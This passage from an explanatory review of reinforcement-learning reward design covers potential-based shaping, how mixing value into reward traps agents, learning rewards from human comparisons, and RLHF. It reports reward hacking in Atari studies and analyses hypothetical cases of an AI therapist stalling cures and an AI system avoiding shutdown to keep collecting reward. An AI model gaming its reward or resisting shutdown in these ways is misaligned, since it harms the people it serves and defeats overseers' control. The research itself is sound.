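where Q stands for the first agent's estimates and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. Since Φ(s′) is the same for every action, it can come out of the maximum, and the two lines become identical. Both agents make the same update, so the gap between them is still Φ(s) afterwards, and by induction it stays that way throughout training.

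In the corridor, let the potential be the optimal value and the step size 0.5. The first agent starts with estimates of zero. When it stays on square 4, it receives a reward of −1 and lowers its estimate for staying from 0 to −0.5. The second agent starts with an estimate of 10 for every action on square 4. When it stays, it receives no reward, so its error is 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 and its estimate for staying falls from 10 to 9.5.

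In any one state, the second agent's estimates are all higher by the same amount, so the two agents rank the actions identically. They also behave the same under any rule that depends only on the differences between estimates, such as always taking the action with the highest estimate, taking that action except for an occasional random one, or choosing actions with the softmax formula.

Bad advice in this form is therefore an error in the value estimates, not in the reward. Experience can correct it, though this may take a long time. Wiewiora notes that, in tasks with a goal, initial estimates below the true values can make the time needed to find the goal grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. A poor potential can cause the same delay.

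The proof covers agents that keep a separate estimate for each state and action. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming the equivalence holds for neural networks, where one update changes the estimates for many states. For small problems, Wiewiora advised setting the starting estimates and leaving the reward unchanged. He thought shaping might still be useful where states vary continuously.

### Ordinary shaping in robotics

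Most of the successful robots that Jeon and colleagues review learned with ordinary shaping rewards, not potential-based ones. This raises the question of why ordinary shaping works so often if it is so dangerous.

Jeon and colleagues tested both forms on a simulated MIT Humanoid, a two-legged robot that had to run at commanded speeds and turning rates. The basic reward covered speed and turning, with penalties for problems such as jerky movement and high torques. Three shaping terms rewarded an upright body, a body height near 0.60 metres, and symmetrical legs. They trained the robot ten times with the basic reward alone, ten times with the shaping terms added directly, and ten times with the same terms as potentials.

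All three versions learned to run about equally well, as measured by the basic reward. The potential-based version learned slightly faster and scored slightly higher, and its results varied less between training runs, with a variance of 0.95 compared with 1.91 for ordinary shaping. Robots trained on the basic reward alone ran with their legs turned inward and often failed in fast turns, and both kinds of shaping fixed these problems.

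The difference appeared when the researchers varied the weight of each shaping term from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. When the ordinary terms had larger weights, the robot pursued the shaping reward at the expense of running. Rewarding an upright body did the most harm, since a runner's torso naturally leans and sways. The potential-based terms worked over a much wider range of weights. Ordinary shaping was safe near the weights the researchers had already found by tuning, just as a forward bonus in the corridor is safe at 1 but not at 3.

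The choice of shaping method also depends on whether a term is a means or an end. Under ordinary shaping, the robot ran with an average body height of 0.596 metres, close to the target of 0.60, and under potential-based shaping it settled at 0.639. If the engineer chose the target only as a hint about how to run, potential-based shaping made better use of it. If the robot has to fit under something, height belongs in the task reward, not in a potential.

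The experiment does not test the theorem in its pure form. Jeon and colleagues found that training was unstable with the discount rate in the shaping term, so they left it out and rewarded Φ(s′) − Φ(s), while still discounting at 0.99 elsewhere. This can be rewritten as

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is correct potential-based shaping, and the rest is an ordinary reward of 1% of the potential on every step. This extra reward may be harmless for a running robot. In the corridor, where the discount rate is 0.9 and the potential is the optimal value, it is 10% of the potential, and staying on square 4 earns 0, the same as leaving. *Embodiment Shapes Rolling Behavior in a Multimodal Infant Model* (2026) still uses the shortcut. It rewards a simulated infant with 100 times the undiscounted change in its progress towards rolling over.

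Müller and Kudenko compared the two forms using advice that was often wrong. A small vision-language model picked which of two images of the robot arm was closer to the goal, and a network trained on these choices then scored each image. Adding these scores directly to the reward for success helped in two of the five main tasks, opening a window and opening a microwave, but interfered with learning in the other three. Using them as a potential improved on the success reward in all five.

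In two other tasks, the model's choices were no better than chance, but agents trained with those choices as a potential still performed no worse than agents trained on the success reward alone. When Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with a labeller that was always wrong, the agent learned more slowly at first but still learned to open the door.

Their comparison included hand-designed rewards that used exact distances, which the vision-language model did not have. Agents generally learned faster with these rewards than with the learned potential. But in the button-pressing task, the hand-designed rewards produced suboptimal policies, and the learned potential did better, even though only 59% of the model's choices there were correct.

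*SHOES* (2026) used standard shaping rewards for posture and gait in the first stage of training a legged robot, and they helped it learn to walk. The second stage adapts the robot to changed hardware, and keeping those rewards there made the policy collapse into standing still or walking conservatively. The researchers set them all to zero for that stage, reasoning that the first stage had already built their effect into the policy.

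Potentials do not always speed up learning, and the theorem does not guarantee that they will. *MAPL* (2026) reports that its own method for teaching robots to walk learned faster with rewards for changes in potential, but that two competing methods often stopped improving early or became unstable with the same rewards. According to *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026), many recent robotics projects reward only success, although researchers are working hard to find denser rewards that would make learning more efficient.

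## How a small mixture of value into reward can ruin a policy

In the corridor, the designer added each square's full value to its reward. Few designers would go that far. More often, a reward function is mostly right but gives a little credit to situations that are only promising. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an environment where a small share of value in the reward makes the agent settle permanently in the worst state available. Such a small share might seem harmless, or even helpful, because it encourages the agent to pass through the same situations a person would on the way to the goal.

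### Degrees of conflation

Their definition measures how much value a proxy reward contains. Let r(s) be the true reward in state s and V\*(s) the value of s under the optimal policy. A proxy r̂ conflates reward and value to degree β, where β is above 0 and at most 1, if

c r̂(s) + k = (1 − β) r(s) + β V\*(s)

in every state, for some positive number c and some number k. At β = 1 the proxy is the value function itself. Adding reward and value in equal parts, as the corridor's designer did, corresponds to β = 0.5. The constants c and k are there because rescaling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change which policy is best in a task that never ends.

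Marklund and colleagues rank policies by average reward per step, so V\* is the differential value from the first section, measured against the best achievable average, r\*. Only differences in value between states matter, so any one state can be assigned a value of 0. The definition also requires that V\* is not r rescaled and shifted, since mixing in value would then change nothing.

### Three states

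The environment has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay".

| State | Reward per step | If the agent moves | If the agent stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Reaches the instrumental state with probability ε, otherwise remains | Remains |
| Instrumental state | −1 | Reaches the terminal goal | Remains |
| Terminal goal | M | Returns to the common state | Returns to the common state |

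A prospector's work is roughly similar. Searching for a site takes a long time and earns nothing, digging costs money, and a find pays well, after which the search starts again.

The best policy is always to move. The agent then spends an average of 1/ε steps in the common state and one step in each of the others, so a lap takes 1/ε + 2 steps and earns M − 1. The worst policy is to go to the instrumental state and stay there, which earns −1 on every step.

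The paper's diagram uses M = 20 and ε = 1/15. A lap then takes 17 steps on average and gives a total reward of 19, so r\* is 19/17, or about 1.12. If the common state has a value of 0, the terminal goal has a value of 20 − 1.12, or about 18.9, because the agent collects 20 and returns to the common state. The instrumental state is one step earlier and has a reward of −1, so its value is −1 − 1.12 + 18.9, or about 16.8. The state with the lowest reward therefore has almost as high a value as the terminal goal.

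Theorem 1 of the paper concerns a proxy that always conflates reward and value to at least some degree β₀ above zero. However small β₀ is, if M is large enough and ε is small enough, every policy that maximises the average proxy reward has an average true reward of −1, because the agent goes to the instrumental state and never leaves.

### Where the best policy changes

A lemma in the paper's appendix gives the condition for this to happen. Write r̂₁, r̂₂ and r̂₃ for the proxy rewards of the common state, the instrumental state and the terminal goal. The agent stays in the instrumental state if r̂₂ is greater than r̂₁ and

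r̂₂ > (r̂₁ + ε r̂₃)/(1 + ε)

The right-hand side is the average proxy reward over the rest of the lap, which consists of 1/ε steps in the common state and one at the goal. Staying in the instrumental state is better if its proxy reward is higher than that average.

The paper does not calculate the degree of conflation at which its example changes, but the lemma determines it. With c = 1 and k = 0, the proxy rewards for M = 20 and ε = 1/15 are

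r̂₁ = 0

r̂₂ = −(1 − β) + 16.76β = −1 + 17.76β

r̂₃ = 20(1 − β) + 18.88β = 20 − 1.12β

Putting these into the condition gives β > 68/539, or about 0.126. The table compares the two policies at several degrees of conflation.

| β | Average proxy reward for staying | Average proxy reward for laps | True average of the policy the proxy favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 0.05 | −0.11 | 1.17 | 1.12 |
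| 0.10 | 0.78 | 1.22 | 1.12 |
| 0.15 | 1.66 | 1.26 | −1 |
| 1 | 16.76 | 2.10 | −1 |

The true average drops abruptly as β increases. The agent behaves perfectly at β = 0.10 and as badly as possible at β = 0.15. A designer who watched it at 0.10 would have no sign that the reward was wrong.

Comparing the two reward functions on ordinary behaviour would not help much either. At β = 0.15, the proxy's correlation with the true reward is 0.99 across the steps of an agent doing laps. The two rewards differ most in the instrumental state, where that agent spends only one step in 17.

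For other values of M and ε, the lemma gives a threshold of

β = (1 + ε + εM) / [1 + ε + (M − 1)(1 + ε + ε²)/(1 + 2ε)]

which is close to ε + 1/M when ε is small and M is large. The approximation has a simple explanation. Conflation adds roughly βM to the reward of the instrumental state. To keep the agent there, this has to cover the true cost of 1 and also exceed the roughly εM per step that the agent could earn by doing laps.

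| Threshold for β | M = 3 | M = 20 | M = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 1/5 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| ε = 1/15 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| ε = 1/100 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Making the threshold arbitrarily small requires both a large prize M and a small ε. With ε fixed at 1/15, the threshold never falls below about 0.07, however large M is, and with M fixed at 20, it never falls below 0.05, however small ε is. Every particular version of the environment therefore tolerates some conflation, and the theorem holds for any β₀ only because M and ε can be chosen after β₀.

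The theorem's proof assumes that ε is below β₀/3 and M is above 9/β₀², which are much stricter bounds than the example needs. For β₀ = 0.15, the proof requires ε below 0.05 and M above 400, but ε = 1/15 and M = 20 are enough for the example.

The paper's informal explanation of the theorem uses a simpler proxy that gives M/20 in the instrumental state and the true reward everywhere else. By the same lemma, this proxy traps the agent only if ε is below 1/19. With the diagram's values, staying would earn 1 per step and laps would earn 21/17 (about 1.24), so the agent would keep doing laps. The explanation specifies a small ε, but the diagram's is slightly too large.

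### Why a small turn is enough

Marklund and colleagues also explain the result geometrically. Each policy divides the agent's long-run time among the three states, and this division can be plotted as a point in a triangle with one corner for each state. The cleaning robot could reach every point in a similar triangle, with one corner for each room. Here the agent can reach only a thin strip along one side, because no policy spends more than 1/17 of its time at the terminal goal.

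The strip is itself a triangle. Its corners are the policies of staying in the common state, staying in the instrumental state, and doing laps. A reward function points in some direction across the triangle, and the best policy is the corner of the strip furthest in that direction.

If we draw the triangle with the terminal goal at the top, the true reward points almost straight up, because M is so much larger than the other rewards. The corner furthest in that direction is therefore the one for laps. But the strip is so flat that its upper edge, which runs from laps to the instrumental corner, is almost horizontal, so the perpendicular to it is also almost vertical. If the proxy's direction tilts past that perpendicular, the instrumental corner becomes the furthest.

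For M = 20 and ε = 1/15, the directions of the true reward and the value function are about 57° apart, but turning the reward only 5.6° towards the value function changes which policy is best. For M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a turn of about 1° is enough. The cleaning robot's proxy was 38° from the true reward, yet training on it to the end still earned 2 out of a possible 3. The harm from a wrong reward therefore depends on the available policies as well as on how wrong the reward is.

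### The two conditions

Marklund and colleagues name two properties that make an environment sensitive to conflation:

- Some states give high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often.
- Some states have high value and the agent can visit them often, but they give rewards well below average.

In this example, removing either property prevents the damage. If ε is 1, the agent leaves the common state at once, and a lap takes three steps. With M still at 20, even a proxy equal to the value function then does no damage, because laps earn 6.67 per step and staying in the instrumental state earns 6.33. If ε is 1/15 but the agent has to leave the instrumental state after one step, laps are best at every degree of conflation.

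The low reward in the second condition affects how much harm the agent does. If the instrumental state gives a reward of 1 instead of −1, the agent gets stuck at a β of only about 0.014, because the proxy has a smaller loss of reward to offset. But the agent's true average falls only from 1.24 to 1. Conflation can therefore change the policy more easily when the instrumental state's reward is higher, but the change does less harm.

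How value enters the reward also matters. Potential-based shaping could use the same values safely, because it rewards only changes in value, so the agent gets no shaping reward for staying in the instrumental state. *ViStep-RL* (2026), which studies image-based agents, proves that a progress reward gives no net reward for going around a loop only if it is the change in some potential function, such as value.

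### A therapist and an off switch

The paper gives two hypothetical examples of how the problem might appear in practice. The first is an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. In exposure therapy, a patient faces a thought that triggers a compulsion, such as handwashing, and resists the compulsion, at first for perhaps a minute and later for longer. A reward function learned from choices between therapists' transcripts would probably give some reward for short periods of abstaining. A cured patient leaves and brings no further reward, so the AI might keep asking for short abstentions and never move on to longer ones.

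The second condition fits this case well. Short abstentions are easy to repeat and valuable as steps towards a cure, but they do the patient little good if nothing follows. Whether the first condition holds depends on how soon another patient arrives. Suppose each session earns a proxy reward of 1, and a cure takes 20 sessions and earns a further 100. If a new patient is always waiting, curing people earns an average of 6 per session, so the AI has no reason to stall. If the next patient would take longer than 100 sessions to arrive, stalling earns more.

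The AI's incentive to delay a cure also depends on what the reward function counts. If it gave reward for every day that a former patient stayed well, a cure would keep earning reward after the patient left, so the AI would have much less reason to delay it.

In the second case, an AI system avoids being shut down. A familiar argument holds that a system with almost any goal has a reason to do this, because it could not achieve the goal once switched off. Marklund and colleagues describe a different reason. If the designer's goal is for the system to shut down, steps towards shutting down have value, and a reward function that conflates reward and value gives some reward for taking them. The system may then stay on to keep collecting this reward.

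In their own description, the system gets its reward for approaching shutdown, so staying on is a means of getting more. This fits poorly with their claim that the system treats self-preservation as an end in itself. The case differs from the familiar argument in its goal, since here even a goal of shutting down leads the system to stay on.

A system can shut down only once, so the first condition holds if the reward comes only at the moment of shutdown. If the system received a high reward for every step it spent switched off, the reward would continue forever, and the system would have a strong reason to shut down. The second condition requires steps that the system can repeat, such as opening and closing the same file. If each step counted only once, the system would eventually run out of steps that count.

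The theorem does not apply directly to a one-off shutdown, because a reward received once adds nothing to an average over infinitely many steps. The problem can be modeled with discounted rewards instead. If shutting down earns 10 once and stalling earns 0.2 per step, stalling forever is worth 20 at a discount factor of 0.99, so the system stalls. At 0.9, stalling is worth 2, so the system shuts down.

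### Limits and later work

Marklund and colleagues state that Theorem 1 covers only their three-state example. They expect the problem in many environments with the same two properties, but leave a general theorem to future work. They also say that their definition is probably too strict for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. Both caveats remain in the version published in the AAAI proceedings, *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026).

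The definition is strict, but this is hard to see in an example with only three states, where any proxy whose direction lies between those of the true reward and the value function fits exactly. Even the proxy that gives M/20 in the instrumental state fits, with a β of about 0.11 in the diagram's version of the environment. With a thousand states, a proxy would have to mix in value in the same proportion everywhere. One that gave too much credit to a single promising state would not fit, although it could trap an agent in the same way.

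The theorem describes the policy that is best for the proxy, but training may not find that policy. An agent that does laps might never stay in the instrumental state long enough to learn that staying earns more proxy reward. The paper reports no new experiments on how often training finds the proxy-optimal policy. Its closest evidence is an earlier study in which an agent trained on a learned reward got stuck on a ladder in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

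The paper calls the resulting policy severely misaligned because no policy can earn less than −1. In their later work on catastrophic performance, Marklund and colleagues argue against using the worst possible outcome as a benchmark, because it represents what a capable and malicious agent would achieve, while the usual worry is about an agent that does harm as a by-product of pursuing something else. In the three-state example, the trapped agent does worse than one that stays in the common state and earns 0. How serious that is depends on what −1 per step represents, which the example doesn't specify.

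A more general result by the same researchers does not fill the gap. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider any proxy that scores outcomes, whatever the source of its errors. They prove a lower bound on how much information about the true reward the proxy must contain for a highly capable agent to optimise it safely. The bound grows with the information needed to identify a safe outcome and with the number of alternatives needed in case some outcomes are unattainable. For a coding agent, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that millions or billions of outcomes might be needed.

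The main theorem assumes that the true reward of one outcome gives no information about the reward of any other. A second version allows groups of similar outcomes to share a reward. The paper also proves that a proxy with little information can still be useful if something limits how hard the agent optimises it. These results don't explain the three-state trap, where a safe reward function consists of just three numbers and a slight error in one of them causes the trouble.

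Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues saw a similar sensitivity in larger environments, including the traffic and pandemic simulators. They tested several methods that learn or correct a reward function using comparisons between runs. With some of these methods, the agent's true return fluctuated or got worse as they added more comparisons. They explain that small changes in the reward function can greatly change how well the policy performs.

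## Whether human comparisons reveal reward, value or advantage

A reward function can include value even if no designer intended it to. Engineers often train the reward function on the choices of people who watch pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and pick the better one. A person may prefer a clip for what happens in it, for what it leads to, or for how well the agent acted, and the learned reward depends on which of these guided the choice.

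### Learning a reward from pairs of clips

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that this method could work with large neural networks. Three processes run at once. The agent acts and trains on rewards from the current reward model. A person compares two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picks the one they prefer, calls a tie, or says they cannot tell. The reward model trains to predict these choices. It is unclear how anyone would write a reward function for a backflip, but a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

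To predict a choice, the reward model scores every step and adds up the scores in each clip. If the totals are R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that the person picks clip 1 is

P = 1/(1 + e^(R₂ − R₁))

Equal totals give each clip a 50% chance of being preferred, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring clip a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Chess ratings predict the winner of a game in the same way. Training adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability of the choices people made. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is far better.

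The formula uses only the difference between the totals, so adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the predictions if the clips are equally long. But the constant can make an agent avoid finishing, as in the corridor. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, point out that the choices may therefore not reveal the best policy in tasks that can end. The constant did no harm in Christiano and colleagues' tasks because they had removed variable endings, though they did so for a separate reason, which was that endings give away information about the task.

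The formula also assumes that people judge only the reward inside each clip. The contractors were told to pick the clip in which better things happened, counting only what they saw and ignoring how the agent had got into its situation, including how many lives it had left. But they still looked ahead in the racing game Enduro, where they tended to reward any progress towards passing another car. This helped because an untrained agent rarely passes a car by chance, and the agent did better than one trained on the game's own score.

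### Three models of the judge

Knox and colleagues describe two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car escapes a crash with only a scrape. Only the scrape is penalized, so the first clip contains more reward, but most people would probably prefer the second. In chess, where all the reward comes at the end, every clip from the middle of a game would contain the same reward.

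Researchers have proposed three scores that a judge might use:

- Partial return is the sum of the rewards in the clip, as in the standard method.
- Bootstrapped return is the partial return plus the value of the clip's final state. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose this model, and they let the value reflect whatever the person believes will happen next, right or wrong.
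- Regret is the total amount by which the agent's actions fall short of the best ones available. It equals the sum of the optimal advantages with the sign reversed, so a clip with lower regret is better. Knox and colleagues propose this model.

Comparing the same two clips by reward, value or advantage can give three different results. Suppose that every step in the corridor now gives a reward of −1, including the step out of the exit, with no prize and no discounting. Squares 1 to 4 then have values of −4, −3, −2 and −1. In clip A, the agent steps back from square 4 to square 3. In clip B, it steps forward from square 1 to square 2.

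| Score | Clip A | Clip B | Chance that the judge picks A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −1 | 50% |
| Bootstrapped return | −1 − 2 = −3 | −1 − 3 = −4 | 73% |
| Summed advantage | −2 | 0 | 12% |

A judge who uses bootstrapped return prefers A because the agent ends up nearer the exit, but a judge who uses regret prefers B because the agent in A moved the wrong way.

In a deterministic environment, the summed advantage equals the bootstrapped return minus the value of the starting state, so the two scores give the same ranking of clips that start in the same state. Partial return and bootstrapped return likewise give the same ranking of clips that end in the same state.

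When outcomes depend on chance, regret is also unaffected by luck. Knox and colleagues consider a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal odds of losing 10 or winning a prize. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases, a perfectly consistent judge who uses partial return ranks winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing, so the choices do not show whether the agent should gamble. A judge who uses regret prefers the gamble if the prize is 11, even when the gamble loses, and prefers the safe action if the prize is 9. Inconsistent judges reveal more about partial return, because how often they pick each clip shows how much the clips' returns differ.

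### When the learned reward is the value function

Marklund and colleagues worked out what happens when people judge by bootstrapped return but the learning method assumes partial return. Their Theorem 2 covers comparisons between single steps from the same state. Suppose one clip goes from state s to state x and the other from s to y. The judge's scores are

r(s) + V(x) and r(s) + V(y)

The reward of s cancels, so the choice depends only on V(x) − V(y). The reward model gives the clips scores of

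r̂(s) + r̂(x) and r̂(s) + r̂(y)

so its prediction depends only on r̂(x) − r̂(y). It fits the choices best when the two differences are equal. If chains of such comparisons link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. The theorem assumes unlimited data.

Theorem 3 applies this to the three-state example from the previous section, with a judge who knows the optimal value function. The policy that is best for the learned reward then stays in the instrumental state and earns −1 per step, the worst possible average, whenever

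M > (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²)

For ε = 1/15, any prize M above about 1.08 is enough to trap the agent. With M at 20, the agent gets trapped for any ε below about 0.93. This happens much more easily than before because the learned reward is now pure value instead of reward with a little value mixed in.

The agent can get trapped even without the assumption of unlimited data. With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, the judge would prefer remaining in the common state to reaching the instrumental state only about once in 19 million comparisons. No real dataset could show such a strong preference accurately, so the learned gap between the two states would probably be much smaller than the true gap in value of 16.8. But a learned gap of only 0.14 between the two states is enough to trap the agent if the reward model gets the gap between the instrumental state and the terminal goal right.

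Longer clips include more true reward for each final value. Marklund and colleagues expect the function learned from such clips to be a mixture of reward and value, which can still trap the agent.

### The ladder in Montezuma's Revenge

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested the method on nine games, using agents that had first learned from human demonstrations. They also froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed.

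Marklund and colleagues describe an agent playing Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder and get a key to complete the level. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. This fits the two conditions for a harmful mixture of reward and value, since the agent can complete the level only once but can stay on the ladder indefinitely. Van Roy credits the ladder result to Christiano and colleagues, but their experiments did not include this game.

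It is less clear that human foresight caused the problem. Most of the labels in the Atari study came from a program that compared only the points scored in each clip, without accounting for what might happen afterwards. The frozen reward models probably learned from these labels, because Ibarz and colleagues took each model from the best of several runs and had only one run per setting with human judges.

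Ibarz and colleagues suggest another cause, imprecise timing in the learned reward. Each clip lasted 25 steps, and a label did not indicate which step had earned the points. If the reward model assigns some of the reward to the steps just before the points arrive, an agent can collect it without ever scoring. The result looks the same as a mixture of reward and value, even though the judge considered only reward.

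The same problem affects a result that Marklund and Van Roy cite as a sign that people's choices depend on future rewards. In some of Christiano and colleagues' robot tasks, a reward learned from 1,400 labels worked slightly better than the true one, perhaps because it gave positive reward to behaviour that usually comes before high reward. But those labels came from a program, not from people.

The human labels in the Atari study are better evidence. The judges preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. Ibarz and colleagues report that this created "reward pits", where the agent repeated fruitless behaviour. In Pong and Breakout, the judges cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain by dropping the ball, because play restarted with an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which the game's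 score does not, and the agent became passive. Simple mistakes in 5% to 10% of labels also contributed to the poor results in that game.

Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only when they froze the reward model. If people keep labelling clips during training, they can rate an exploit lower once the agent starts using it often. Christiano and colleagues saw a similar difference in Pong. When all the labels came from the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to endless rallies.

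### When the learned reward is the advantage function

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, studied the case where people judge by regret but the learning method assumes they judge by partial return. The method then learns an approximation of the optimal advantage function and uses it as if it were the reward.

If the advantage function is exact, this mistake doesn't change the optimal policies, because potential-based shaping with the optimal value function produces the same reward. The optimal policies also stay the same whatever discount rate the agent then uses, because an optimal action always earns zero and any other action earns less.

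Value and advantage differ so much as rewards because value describes where the agent is, while advantage describes how good its latest action was. In a task that never ends, the advantage of a step from s to s′ with a certain outcome is

A = r(s) − r\* + V(s′) − V(s)

where r\* is the best achievable average reward. Around any loop, the values cancel, and only the true rewards minus r\* are left. A loop that earns less than the best average therefore has a negative total. In the three-state example, staying in the instrumental state has an advantage of about −2.1 per step, while doing laps has an average advantage of zero. With the value function as the reward, staying earns 16.8 per step and laps earn 2.1.

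The same human choices can produce either function. In the comparisons of Theorem 2, both clips start in the same state, so a judge who uses regret makes the same choices as one who uses bootstrapped return. If the reward model takes only the state as input, it can reflect a preference for reaching x only by giving x a high reward, which the agent then also receives for staying there. If the model also takes the action as input, it can give a high reward for moving to x and a low one for staying. Unless judges also compare clips that start in different states, their choices leave a separate constant undetermined for each state.

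Ibarz and colleagues gave their reward model only screen images, without the action. Each input contained four frames, which show some movement, so the model could still partly distinguish climbing a ladder from standing on it.

### Loops in a learned advantage function

A learned advantage function contains errors, so its highest value in a state may not be zero. In the corridor where every step has a reward of −1, the exact advantages are 0 for stepping forward, −1 for staying still and −2 for stepping back. If the learned values are all 0.5 too high and are used as rewards, staying still gives −0.5 per step, so the agent leaves. If they are all 1.5 too high, staying still gives +0.5 per step, so the agent never leaves. Both versions fit comparisons between clips of equal length equally well.

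More generally, if some loop has a positive total reward, an agent that does not discount can earn unlimited reward by repeating it, so it avoids finishing. If every loop has a negative total reward, the agent finishes if it can, even in a task where the best policy continues forever.

Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small grid worlds, using artificial judges that followed the regret model. They varied the number of comparisons from 10 to 1,000, used clips of one or two steps, and made the judges either consistent or noisy, for a total of 1,080 runs. In each run, one agent treated the learned function as a reward and maximised the total, while another took the action with the highest learned advantage in each state. They predicted that which agent did better would depend on the sign of the best loop's total and on whether the task's true best policy finishes.

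The two agents performed differently in only 75 runs. Of those, 73 matched the prediction, and in the other two both agents were close to optimal. The mistake was therefore harmless in most of these small worlds, which may help explain why the standard method works well even if people do not judge by partial return. But Knox and colleagues did not determine what makes the best loop's total positive or negative, so a designer cannot easily tell in advance whether an agent will avoid finishing.

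One partial remedy is to let clips continue past the end of the task, with zero reward for each extra step. Comparisons with these clips help determine the missing constant. In the experiments, this moved the highest learned advantage in each state closer to zero, though not all the way. Choosing actions directly by their learned advantages avoids the problem, because adding a constant does not change which action has the highest advantage. Knox and colleagues prefer this approach when judges follow the regret model, and warn against relying on the partial-return assumption.

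### How people actually judge

Ho and colleagues studied in 2015 how people teach with rewards and punishments. According to Marklund and colleagues, people in the study often graded an action by how good it was compared with the best one, not by its immediate reward. Treating these grades as rewards could encourage an agent to remain in unrewarding states. An exact advantage function is safe to use as a reward, and it gives a correct action a score of zero. But people often praise a correct action, which gives it a positive score, so an agent can collect praise by going around in a loop.

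Knox and colleagues (2022) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to compare clips of an agent making deliveries on a grid with various road surfaces. The regret model predicted the workers' choices better than partial return did, and reward functions learned with the regret model led to policies that better matched the intended goal.

This is good evidence against pure partial return, but it does not show that people generally judge by regret. The delivery task involved no randomness, so it could not test whether people ignore luck. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise the best action, and Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less likely when the judges lack expertise. For example, a beginner watching strong chess players may not be able to tell a good sacrifice from a mistake.

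Instructions may also change how people judge. Christiano and colleagues told contractors to ignore how many lives an agent had left. An agent with more lives ends the clip in a better position, so this instruction discourages contractors from judging by bootstrapped return. Contractors picking the clip in which "better things happen" could still judge by either reward or regret.

### Learning reward and value together

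Marklund and Van Roy propose learning a reward function and a value function from the same comparisons. Their method keeps the logistic formula but scores each clip by its summed reward plus the learned value of its final state. After fitting both functions to the choices, it discards the value function and trains the agent on the reward alone. In chess, a preference for clips that capture a queen could raise the learned value of the resulting positions without adding a reward for captures.

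Marklund and Van Roy's method can work even when people are wrong about how the world works. Suppose someone wants a robot to reach a treasure on the right and wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right. They may prefer a clip of the robot moving left. A learning method that assumes people judge by regret and have correct beliefs may infer that the left edge has a high reward. Marklund and Van Roy's method can instead assign the edge a high value, which is not used to train the agent.

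They proved that this separation works under two assumptions. The first is that some reward function expresses the person's long-run preferences. The second is that the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following the first clip to the one they imagine following the second, and that the starting point has no lasting effect on those imagined futures. Under these assumptions, if a reward function and a value function together match all the person's preferences between clips, the reward function also matches their long-run preferences.

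Marklund and Van Roy also compared which learning methods recover a suitable reward function from unlimited data:

| How the person judges | Method assumes partial return | Method assumes summed advantage | Method assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Summed advantage | Only if the person's beliefs are correct | Only if the person's beliefs are correct | Only if the person's beliefs are correct |
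| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The middle row also assumes that the agent knows how the environment works. If people judge by regret and hold mistaken beliefs, none of the three methods is guaranteed to work, so even with this proposal, researchers still need to find out how people judge.

Marklund and Van Roy tested their method on a grid of 25 squares with two simulated people. Both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner, but one wrongly believed that the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The method recovered the same reward function from both people's choices. With rewards ranging from 0 to 1, it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1. That is a lot for 25 squares. Christiano and colleagues used 5,500 human comparisons for an Atari game, although their neural networks could generalise between similar screens.

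The researchers deliberately made the test difficult by leaving out pairs of clips that ended in the same square. Learning slowed further when they multiplied the value function by up to eight, because differences in value then dominated the choices. Learning sped up when every clip ended in the same square, because the final values cancelled and the choices depended only on reward.

The method also needs clips that allow reward and value to be separated. In the single-step comparisons of Theorem 2, the starting state's reward cancels, so the choices depend only on differences in value. Fitting two functions to that data would leave the reward undetermined. Similarly, choices between two chatbot answers to the same prompt cannot separate reward from value on their own, because each answer's reward is always added to the value of the conversation that follows.

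## Reward models and over-optimisation in reinforcement learning from human feedback

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a huge body of text, and then usually adapt it using human judgements. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which learns from comparisons between whole answers instead of video clips. Liu and colleagues describe three stages:

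1. The model learns to imitate good answers written by people.
2. The model writes several answers to each prompt, people choose the better of two, and a reward model learns to predict their choices.
3. Reinforcement learning makes answers with high scores from the reward model more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the model produced by the first stage.

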